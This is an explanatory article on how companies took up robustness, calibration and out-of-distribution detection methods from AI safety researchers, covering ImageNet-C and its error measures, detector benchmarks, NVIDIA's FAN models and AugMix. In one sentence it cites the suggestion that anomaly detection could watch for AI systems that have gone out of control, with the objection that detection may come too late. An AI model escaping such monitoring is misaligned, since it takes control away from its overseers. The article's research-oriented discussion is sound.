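# How industry has used robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection methods from AI safety researchers

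## The problem, the researchers and the evidence of adoption

Machine learning models that do well on data like their training data often do badly on other data, with no sign that they are failing. Research on robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses this weakness. Robustness is the ability to stay accurate when conditions worsen. Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence in its predictions and its accuracy. OOD detection means recognizing inputs that differ, in kind or in condition, from the training data. Statisticians and engineers had worked on versions of these problems for decades when, from about 2016, researchers worried about AI safety took them up and published tests and methods that any company could use. Showing how far companies adopted these methods requires different evidence from showing how well the methods work.

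### From image to probability

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Suppose a carmaker trains a neural network to sort camera images of road signs into four classes: stop, yield, speed limit and no entry. The network turns the pixels of an image, through many layers of arithmetic, into four raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, negative ones included, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into positive numbers that sum to one. If the logits are z₁ to z₄, the probability of class i is

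pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)).

If a photograph of a stop sign yields logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 159.5. "Stop" therefore gets a probability of 148.4/159.5, or 93%.

Suppose the camera now faces a round red pizza advertisement, and every logit comes out four points lower, at 1, −2, −3 and −4. The output for "stop" is still 93%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. The four probabilities must also sum to one, and no class stands for "none of these". The carmaker could add a fifth class for everything else, but the network would need training examples of everything else. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said in an interview with Creighton (2018), *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, that nobody can collect labelled training data for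 every kind of unknown object.

The exponential also turns small differences between the raw scores, or logits, into large differences in apparent certainty. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives the leading class 73%, a gap of 3 gives it 95%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. As a result, the network rarely spreads its probability evenly across the classes, even when the input is nonsense. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier that got fewer than 2% of real test digits wrong. On the noise, its average probability for the digit it picked was 91%.

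More ordinary training data does not solve this problem. Dietterich's team tried conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels, or an empty set when nothing fits. The method was as accurate as promised on familiar classes, but the results on new classes were terrible, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*. As the training set grew, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) came to assign the new objects to the old classes with very high confidence. The team saw a similar effect in a neural network trained on ten classes of small photographs and then shown sprites from the computer game Nethack.

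### Three goals for one classifier

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set two aims for a model under such a shift. It should often perform well, and it should be able to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They give the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which makes many errors on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. Some of the researchers had seen this problem in systems they had trained.

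Developers can correct for some shifts by reweighting the training data. If the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not (the covariate shift assumption), they can weight each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. If fog covers 1% of the training images but 20% of the images on the road, each foggy image counts twenty times. The method becomes less reliable as the weights grow, and it can't correct for fog if the training set has no foggy images. Amodei and colleagues raise an objection that seems more serious, which is that the assumption is untestable, so the correction can fail silently.

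*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Amodei and colleagues raise a further objection: the assumption is untestable, so the correction can fail silently."*

In practice the two aims become three goals, because to tell when a model performs badly, researchers need both to calibrate its confidence and to detect inputs unlike its training data.

The first problem is staying accurate on degraded inputs. A classifier should still recognize a stop sign in fog or through a dirty lens. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of ordinary degradations and built ImageNet-C to measure it. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst small alteration that an attacker could design against a particular model.

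A classifier can be well calibrated and still inaccurate. If fog cuts its accuracy to 60% and its average stated confidence also falls to 60%, it is still calibrated, but it misreads 40% of signs. Calibration describes many predictions taken together, and it assumes that one of the classifier's possible answers is right. The pizza advertisement is none of the four kinds of sign, so any way of dividing 100% among them would be misleading.

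That case needs a detector. In Dietterich's scheme, the system gives each object an anomaly score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm and takes a safety action, such as slowing down and pulling over. A badly calibrated model can still supply a useful score, because a detector only has to rank strange inputs above normal ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the top probability, though misleading as a measure of confidence, tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones.

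Setting the threshold is hard without examples of the unknown. Dietterich's team set it using an unlabelled sample of objects from the road and an estimate of the share that belonged to no known class. Creighton reports that, if the estimate is not too low, the method guarantees with high probability that the alarm catches a chosen fraction of unknown objects, such as 99%. The guarantee does not cover false alarms or specify what the car should do after an alarm. Braking hard, for example, is a poor choice if the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow on an icy road.

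A system can meet all three goals and still fail in some situations. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists stop signs that a driver should disregard: one on a shirt, one on the side of a bus, and one held upside down by a traffic officer. A classifier can label such a sign correctly, with justified confidence, and the car can still be wrong to stop.

### The researchers and their motives

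Funding for this work came before the best-known papers. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for research proposals on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The call was the first wave of a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

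Dietterich's project was among them, with a recommended $200,000 for anomaly detection and for systems that act cautiously in the face of "unknown unknowns". In a press release from Oregon State University, he named basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks as the most realistic dangers of AI, ahead of machines that run amok. On his home page, *Thomas G. Dietterich*, he also credits funders outside AI safety for his work on anomaly detection, namely the US defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and Huawei, which made a gift.

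*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in 2016, from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It set out five research problems about accidents, including distribution shift, and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot that might try to wash a pet with soap the first time it encountered one. Amodei and colleagues wrote that discussing extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and they preferred to focus on practical problems with current methods. One of them, Paul Christiano, had a Future of Life Institute grant. Another, Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, is also listed as a grantee, but Kumar's page lists his $88,050 award as being for a summer programme in "applied rationality and cognition", so it is not evidence of funding for robustness research.

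Dan Hendrycks is the link between most of the work. In a 2016 paper, he and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems* and wrote that estimating model error is of great concern to AI safety. According to Hendrycks's home page, Steinhardt later co-advised his doctorate at Berkeley. An Open Philanthropy fellowship helped pay for the doctorate. The acknowledgements of the ImageNet-C paper list a Future of Life Institute grant but don't identify it. The grant is most likely Dietterich's, though his proposal was about unfamiliar objects rather than blurred photographs.

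In 2021 Hendrycks, Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They placed robustness under "withstanding hazards" and anomaly detection and calibration under "monitoring". The other two headings covered alignment and the wider setting in which people use AI. They also argued that competition pushes companies to cut corners, citing Boeing's 737 MAX, and that regulation usually arrives only after a disaster. Researchers who had solutions ready, they argued, could lower the cost of safe systems and let regulators ask for more.

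In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had kept existential risk implicit and avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because they did not want to alienate machine learning researchers. He hoped to win them over with interesting problems and prestige, and wanted more than a third of the field to work on safety. He also said he had written his first notes for the agenda five years earlier, around the time of his paper with Gimpel.

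A year later, *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) argued that the same problems matter for existential risk. It suggested that anomaly detection could help watch for AI systems that have gone out of control, and compared calibration to keeping the dials of a chemical plant accurate. It also recorded the objection that a detector may notice such a system too late to stop it. The objection is much weaker for a detector in a car or a clinic, where one strange input is a small event and a person can often step in. That difference helps explain how research motivated by existential risk could interest companies with more immediate concerns.

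"Safety-motivated" can have a narrow or a broad meaning. The narrow sense covers researchers who stated a concern with AI safety or accepted funding meant for it, including Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Dietterich. The broad sense covers anyone who tries to make models reliable. Three other well-known methods came from researchers who belong by default to the broad group. Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, a one-number correction for overconfidence. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks. Yixuan Li and colleagues proposed the energy score, an OOD detector that uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Li is the closest of these to the narrow group, having written a survey of the field with Hendrycks, but working together on a paper does not establish that they had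 the same motive.

### What counts as adoption

Companies rarely publish the insides of their products, so the evidence that a method has reached industry comes in several forms of unequal weight. Five degrees of adoption are worth keeping apart:

- A function in a software library. An engineer at the carmaker can apply the method to the sign classifier with little effort. Downloads show interest, but not whether any copy runs in a car.
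- A figure in a published model evaluation. Developers report how their model scored on a robustness test. The test affected what they measured, and perhaps nothing that they built.
- A clause in a standard or test procedure. A regulator, standards body or buyer asks how the classifier behaves in fog, or asks for a monitor on its inputs. Such clauses may bind or merely advise, and many name a goal without naming a method.
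- A documented part of a product. A manual, regulatory filing or engineering report describes the component in the system that customers use.
- A measured benefit in live use. Someone compared the system with and without the method under real conditions and found fewer misread signs, or fewer crashes. This is the hardest evidence to get, since it takes a fair comparison and a company willing to publish it.

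Methods don't always pass through these degrees of adoption in order. A firm can ship an input monitor that no standard requires, and a popular library function may never be used outside research. A method may also be in use without any public record of it.

A product may use a method that resembles one in a paper without having taken it from that paper. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces interest in anomaly detection back to 1969 and describes research communities that worked on nearly the same problem with little contact. Three of them each considered training on samples of unusual data to be new, one as "outlier exposure", another as "background modeling" and the third as part of semi-supervised anomaly detection. Corruption tests also have several origins. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier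 sets of degraded traffic-sign images, and speech researchers had shared noisy test recordings since at least 2000. A carmaker that tests its classifier on artificial fog could have taken the idea from any of these sources or from its own test drivers.

Industry also influenced the researchers. When Hendrycks and colleagues recommended simulated data for rare events, they cited precedents from industry, including a 2019 talk by Drago Anguelov on machine learning for autonomous driving. The evidence that a company took a method from the researchers is stronger if the company cites their work in its own documents, if it uses the method's name, code or test images, or if one of the researchers moved to the company.

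## ImageNet-C: testing image classifiers on blur, noise and weather

ImageNet-C is easy to trace because the people who use it generally name it and cite its paper. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by deliberately degrading photographs. There was already some evidence that commercial systems needed such a test. They cite a 2017 study in which Hosseini and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision API, an image-recognition service for developers, fail by adding random specks of noise to its input images.

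### Building the test set

The raw material is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare networks on 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation images, which networks do not train on, and wrote programs that apply 15 corruptions in four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete units; and impulse noise, the coloured specks that bit errors can cause.
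- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera that moves rapidly towards the object (zoom blur).
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. They range from barely noticeable changes to ones that nearly destroy the picture. Where possible, the corruptions also vary within a severity, so each foggy image, for example, has a different fog pattern. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

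Under the ImageNet-C protocol, researchers should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so clearly if they do. No one enforces this rule, so it depends on researchers reporting honestly. Networks tend to learn the particular corruption they are trained on and little else. In earlier experiments, a network fine-tuned on one type of blur did not cope with other blurs, so a network trained on all 15 corruptions could score well and still fail on a new one. Researchers may train with other distortions and with ordinary cropping and mirroring, and they can use four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation) for tuning.

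### Corruption error, worked through

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the yardstick, gets 92.3% of images with impulse noise wrong, averaged over the five severities, but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a network's errors by AlexNet's. If E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates on one corruption at severities 1 to 5, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, the corruption error is

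CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, became a standard point of comparison. On fog, its average error is about 54.1% and AlexNet's is 81.9%, so its corruption error is 54.1/81.9, or 66%. Its corruption error is lower on brightness (57%) and higher on frosted glass (89%). Its mCE, the average over all 15 corruption types, is 76.7%.

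A low mCE can come about in two ways. The network may resist corruption, or it may simply be a better classifier that started from fewer errors. The relative corruption error separates the two by subtracting the error on clean images first:

relative CE = (average E − clean E) / (average A − clean A).

ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%. Fog raises these error rates to 54.1% and 81.9%, so ResNet-50 loses fewer points of accuracy than AlexNet. Its relative error for fog, the ratio of the two increases, is (54.1 − 23.9)/(81.9 − 43.5) = 30.2/38.4, or 79%. JPEG compression raises ResNet-50's error by about 23 points and AlexNet's by only about 17, a relative error of 132%. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's relative error, called relative mCE, is 105.0%.

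### From AlexNet to ResNet

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%, which means it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more between clean and corrupted images. Based on error rates calculated from the published table, ResNet-50 gets about 61% of the corrupted images wrong, 37 points more than on clean ones. AlexNet gets about 79% wrong, a rise of 35 points.

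| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from higher accuracy in general, and that corruption robustness had barely changed. The comparison slightly favors AlexNet, because it already gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and so its error has less room to rise. On impulse noise, its error is above 92%, which is close to the maximum. Still, years of work on architecture had not produced networks that lose little accuracy on corrupted images, and tests on clean images could not have shown this.

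The last two rows of the table show that a network's design does affect its robustness. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, and larger networks in the same families do better still. Removing noise from each image before classifying it made ResNet-50 less robust, raising its mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the filter also erased fine detail from images that had no noise. Training on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. The next section covers AugMix, a training method that Hendrycks and colleagues built with this benchmark in mind.

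The same paper introduced a second test, ImageNet-P, made up of short sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes very slightly from one frame to the next, for instance by sliding one pixel sideways. A network's score is its flip probability, the share of adjacent frame pairs on which it changes its answer, again divided by AlexNet's. On sequences that gradually rescale the picture, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Such changes matter for any classifier that runs on video. A sign classifier that alternates between "stop" and "yield" as the car approaches is of little use even if most of its answers are right.

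### Object detectors and their libraries

Driving software has to locate objects as well as classify them, so a classification benchmark tests only part of its task. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) extended the ImageNet-C approach to detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. The paper applied the same 15 corruptions at the same five severities to three standard datasets: Pascal VOC and COCO, which contain everyday scenes, and Cityscapes, which contains city streets. The corrupted versions are called Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

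Their scoring does not use AlexNet as a baseline. The mean performance under corruption, mPC, is the detector's usual score averaged over all 75 conditions. The relative performance, rPC, is mPC divided by the score on clean images. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, kept 60% of its performance on Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, where its score fell from 36.4 to 12.2. Cityscapes contains many small objects, which may explain why performance fell most there. Upgrading the part of the detector that encodes the image raised rPC. More elaborate methods for drawing boxes made almost no difference, since later stages cannot recover an object that the encoding has lost.

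Michaelis and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. They added to the training set a copy of each image, repainted with the textures of paintings. On Cityscapes-C, this raised the score on corrupted images from 12.2 to 17.2 and lowered the score on clean images by 0.1 points.

The software made the work easy to adopt. The researchers rewrote the corruption functions to handle images of any size and released them as imagecorruptions, a Python package installable with one command. They also added their test code to MMDetection, an open-source library of object detectors. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking* page describes a script that tests a detector on any choice of corruptions and severities, and lists clean and corrupted scores for 12 ready-made detectors. The best detector keeps 65% of its performance on corrupted images, and most keep between 50% and 57%. The Chinese documentation,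 MMDetection's *robustness benchmarking*, also includes the script. The documentation shows that a software library has adopted the test, but not how many engineers run it.

Later researchers extended the tests to other sensors. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Their affiliations include the AI company RealAI and a machine learning centre that Tsinghua University runs with the car-parts supplier Bosch. One of their three test sets is called Waymo-C because it is built on Waymo's public driving data, but this doesn't show that Waymo uses the test.

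### Figures in company papers, and NVIDIA's toolkit

Large technology companies adopted ImageNet-C as a standard benchmark for reporting results. In 2020 Qizhe Xie and colleagues at Google reported results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P for Noisy Student, a network that learns partly from labels produced by an earlier version of itself. Its mCE on ImageNet-C was 28.3%, compared with the previous best of 45.7%. Meta was still using ImageNet-C in 2025, when *DINOv3*, its report on a family of general-purpose vision models, included it among eight ImageNet test sets. The researchers froze the model, trained a single linear layer on top of it with ordinary ImageNet photographs, and tested the combination on each set. They describe DINOv3 as the most robust to corruptions of the models compared.

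The practice is not universal. The table in *DINOv3* also lists three very large networks trained on JFT, Google's in-house image collection, with results copied from a 2023 paper. These networks have scores on several other robustness sets but none on ImageNet-C. Google may still have run the test, since the missing score shows only that no comparable figure was available for the table.

NVIDIA has used corruption results to promote networks that customers can build with. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022), by NVIDIA researchers and academic colleagues, introduced a family of networks called FAN (Fully Attentional Network) and presented them as highly robust to corruptions absent from their training. The researchers also released corrupted versions of COCO and Cityscapes with the code. The largest FAN model reached an mCE of 35.8% on ImageNet-C,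 less than half of ResNet-50's.

NVIDIA then added FAN to TAO, a toolkit companies use to adapt pretrained vision models to their own cameras and products. NVIDIA's developer blog post *Improve Accuracy and Robustness of Vision AI Apps with Vision Transformers* gives each FAN model's accuracy on clean and corrupted ImageNet images. The smallest model scores 80.1% on clean images and 57.4% on corrupted ones, and the largest scores 84.3% and 68.3%. These are plain accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with mCE. The two models differ by about 4 points on clean images and 11 on corrupted ones, so a customer with cameras in a dusty factory would have more reason to choose the larger model than the clean scores alone suggest.

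NVIDIA's *TAO Non-commercial Pretrained FAN Classification Model*, the document that accompanies the downloadable weights, repeats the claim of state-of-the-art robustness and recommends FAN for cases where the test data differ from the training data. But its key performance indicator is accuracy on clean ImageNet images. It also warns that the model may not do well on different data distributions and advises further training on the customer's own images. That advice is sensible, but the robustness claim is hard to use because the document gives no score on corrupted images for these weights and no guidance on repeating the test after retraining.

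On the scale of adoption set out earlier, ImageNet-C reached published evaluations and marketing, where it helped to sell FAN as a component in a commercial toolkit. There is no public record that NVIDIA or any other company required a product to reach a given mCE before release, and it is unknown whether the benchmark ever stopped a weak component from shipping.

### Does artificial fog predict real failures?

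Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that progress on the benchmark should indicate general gains in robustness, because its 15 corruptions were so varied. Taori, Dave and colleagues made the most serious challenge to this claim in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). One of them, Nicholas Carlini, later co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Hendrycks.

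"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, for about a billion predictions in all. It distinguished synthetic shifts, made by altering existing images, from natural shifts, which use unaltered photographs from a different source. For example, Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure to get new photographs of the same classes. Every network did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set.

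The analysis depends on a measure called effective robustness. Suppose that one network falls from 80% to 75% when the data shift, and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. Relative mCE addresses the same difficulty by comparing with AlexNet. Taori and colleagues compared with a whole population instead. They plotted 78 ordinary networks, with accuracy on the standard test on one axis and accuracy on the shifted test on the other, and fitted a line, β. For ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect. Effective robustness is a network's height above that line:

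ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on standard data).

If ordinary networks with 80% standard accuracy typically get 68% on the shifted set, a network with the same standard accuracy that gets 75% has an effective robustness of 7 points. A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in a network's shifted accuracy when a training technique is applied. It is needed because a technique can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the standard and shifted sets. For example, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but their accuracy on the hardest frames was 8.5 points lower than without that training.

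Most of the techniques tested, including many that worked on synthetic shifts, gave no effective robustness on natural ones. Performance on synthetic corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2 and similar sets, a network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above the accuracy predicted from its standard ImageNet results, and Noisy Student scored 1.1 points above. Another network, trained on 300 million of Google's images, scored slightly below its predicted accuracy.

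These findings undercut the claim that a good mCE indicates robustness in general. ImageNetV2 is a new set of ordinary photographs, without added fog or blur, and there is no strong reason why a network made robust to snow should do better on them. The findings do not show whether a good score on artificial fog predicts good performance in real fog, which a carmaker would want to know.

The evidence on that narrower question is mildly favourable. Michaelis and colleagues had found that adding repainted images to the training data helped on their artificial corruptions, and they tested the same method on driving footage. Detectors trained on daytime images kept 72% of their performance at night, and 75% with the repainted images added. In snow the figure rose from 85% to 87%. Rain had almost no effect either way, since many of the "rainy" images showed little more than a wet road. The only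 large improvement, from 51% to 72%, was in dense fog that was itself simulated, though more carefully than the fog in ImageNet-C.

Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues replied directly in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, first released in 2020. They assembled four new test sets of real-world shifts, covering artistic style, real blur, and changes of place, time and camera. Larger networks and artificially altered training images could improve accuracy on some of these sets, and gains on synthetic benchmarks could carry over to real-world shifts, contrary to the earlier claims. The methods helped most where the shift affected texture and fine image statistics, as blur and drawing style do. They did not help with some other shifts, such as a change of country, and no method helped consistently across all the sets. These results contradict the strong version of the objection, that synthetic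 tests are uninformative about natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless accepted that a single benchmark cannot measure robustness as a whole, and urged researchers to test on several kinds of shift at once.

One of the four sets, ImageNet-R, became a standard companion to ImageNet-C. It contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, so a network that recognises a dog mainly by the texture of its fur will do badly. Another companion, ImageNet-A, came from some of the same researchers and also uses unedited images. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites and kept those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Selecting for one network's mistakes made the test hard but biased its results. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance, while scores rose very fast among those slightly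 more accurate.

A further criticism concerns the choice of corruptions. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) pointed out that seven of the 15 are kinds of noise or blur, and that there are no rotations, shifts of position or objects blocking the view. Ospici worked at the IT company Atos, and the team drew up its own list with video surveillance and production lines in mind. In their experiments, a network trained on any one kind of noise became robust to the other kinds too, and the same held for blur. An average over the 15 corruptions therefore counts robustness to noise three times and robustness to blur four times. A good mCE is little evidence that a classifier will work on a production line where parts arrive tilted or half hidden. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural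 Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. A company that knows its own conditions would probably do better to choose its corruptions than to adopt all 15.

### When the training data already contain the test

ImageNet-C was a fair test of unfamiliar conditions as long as networks were trained on ImageNet, where most photographs are clear. Newer vision models are trained on hundreds of millions of lightly filtered web images or more, including many that are blurred, grainy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued in *LAION-C* that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for such models. A high score may show that a model generalises well, or only that its training data included similar corruptions. Two of the five authors work at Google DeepMind, and two, Wieland Brendel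 and Robert Geirhos, helped build the detection benchmarks in 2019.

The researchers supported the claim in three ways. They searched LAION, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures that resembled those in ImageNet-C. They tested 58 models on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes and found that scores had plateaued, leaving little difference between good models and better ones. They also measured how far the test images are from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a neural network and compares the statistics of the resulting features. Identical sets would score zero, and ImageNet-C scored about 40.

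Their replacement, LAION-C, scored about 70. It uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. They rebuild the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, break it into bent vertical lines, cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, shift strips of it sideways with false colours, or lay a checkerboard of light and dark over it. The test set has more than 130,000 images at five intensities, and models' results differ far more on it than on ImageNet-C. The distorted images still contain enough information to recognise the object. One large model's accuracy on the sticker images rose from 25% to 67% after it was trained on the distortions.

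Li and colleagues also brought 19 students into a dark laboratory and collected 11,400 answers. Each participant had 2.5 seconds to look at an image and 2 more to pick one of the 16 classes, with a bonus for good performance. The best models matched the best people on the mosaic, glitch and vertical-line images, although people did better on the most severe vertical lines. On stickers, shapes and the checkerboard, the best models did far better than people. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of the day "decidedly subhuman", which is no longer true of the best models on this kind of task.

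The models made different mistakes from the participants, and a short time limit favours a machine, so the result does not mean that models now handle bad images as people do. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) gave six people unlimited time to classify photographs behind geometric masks. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty, while that of several models often fell sharply even with faint masks. The comparison was small, and the researchers had chosen a mask that was particularly effective against models. Given the two experiments, it looks premature to say that machines are now generally more robust than people, or less.

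Zimmerli and colleagues also give some idea of where the improvement came from. They tested 36 models on six groups of altered images, including ImageNet-C, and measured the failure rate as how often an alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one. This rate was about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as many training images, and about 13 points lower with ten times as many parameters. Larger models tend to be trained on more images, so the two effects are hard to separate. A version of DINOv2, Meta's predecessor to DINOv3, had the lowest rate, at 10.3%. Meta had selected DINOv2's training images carefully, and models trained on over a hundred times as much data did no better.

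The complaint that ImageNet-C's distortions have become familiar to models matters less to companies than to researchers. A carmaker wants its vision model to cope with fog, even if the model does so because it has seen a lot of fog. LAION-C is better for studying how models respond to something new, because it uses distortions that no camera produces. ImageNet-C is more useful to someone buying a factory camera, provided they don't treat the score as evidence about conditions it doesn't test.

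### Where researchers use it in 2026

The plateau applies to the largest models. Networks trained on ImageNet alone can still improve a lot, and researchers still rank methods by mCE. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), published at one of the main machine learning conferences, does so on ImageNet-C and three variants of it. Its baseline ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, the same as in 2019. A modern training recipe lowers that to 66.5%, and ConvNeXt-base, a newer design, has an mCE of 53.6%. The paper's own method finds the internal features that change least under corruption and reinforces them. It lowers the plain ResNet-50's mCE to 72.4%, but also lowers accuracy on clean images by about one point.

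Researchers now also use ImageNet-C to study test-time adaptation, where a model continues to adjust itself after deployment. Typically, the model makes predictions on a batch of unlabelled images, then changes some of its parameters to make those predictions more confident. The idea is that a mild shift, such as light fog, often lowers a model's confidence without changing its top answer, so raising its confidence in that answer adjusts the parameters in the right direction. Over long periods this can go wrong, because the model also becomes more confident in its mistakes.

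One remedy is to occasionally ask a person for the right answer. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) studied how to time these requests when labels are scarce. Its system requests a label when the share of confident predictions in the current batch is unusually high compared with recent batches, because a correction is then more likely to take effect. It picks the image in that batch on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model. On ImageNet-C and three natural test sets, the system matched or beat earlier methods with up to half as many labels.

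ImageNet-C suits this work because the experimenter controls when the corruption changes, for example from fog to snow. Huzaifa and colleagues ran it in two ways, once restoring the original model whenever the corruption changed and once letting the model adapt through the whole sequence. In both cases the model learns from the corrupted images, which the original protocol discouraged. That rule makes little sense here, because the benchmark is in effect being used to simulate changing conditions.

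*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) put the corruption programs to a still more distant use, to test whether researchers can remove one concept from a vision model's internal representation without harming the rest. The test needed pairs of images identical except for that concept. Corruption programs supply such pairs easily, since every foggy photograph they produce has a clear original.

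## AugMix: mixing altered images during training

ImageNet-C measures how much accuracy a classifier loses on degraded images, and *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) tries to reduce that loss. It is a form of data augmentation, the practice of altering training images so that a model learns to ignore the alterations. The benchmark's rules forbid training on the test corruptions, so AugMix tries to get general robustness from other, milder alterations. It combines random image operations with a penalty for inconsistent answers.

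All six AugMix researchers gave Google or DeepMind as their affiliation, so people in industry helped build the method as well as adopting it. Two of them, Ekin Cubuk and Barret Zoph, had also worked on AutoAugment, which searches for the combination of operations that gives the highest accuracy. AugMix took its list of operations from AutoAugment, and the experiments compared AugMix with AutoAugment, among other methods.

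### From one photograph to a mixture

Suppose the carmaker has a clear photograph of a stop sign. AugMix makes a new training image from it in four steps:

1. It takes a list of simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or shearing the picture, reducing the number of colour levels, and inverting the brightest pixels.
2. It builds three chains. Each chain applies between one and three random operations to the original photograph, at random strengths.
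3. It draws three random weights that sum to one, and averages the three results pixel by pixel using those weights.
4. It blends this average with the original photograph in a random proportion.

If x is the original, c₁ to c₃ are the chains, w₁ to w₃ the weights and m the share of the original, then

x_aug = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x)

x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution and m from a Beta distribution. At the default setting, all combinations of weights are equally likely, and so are all values of m between 0 and 1.

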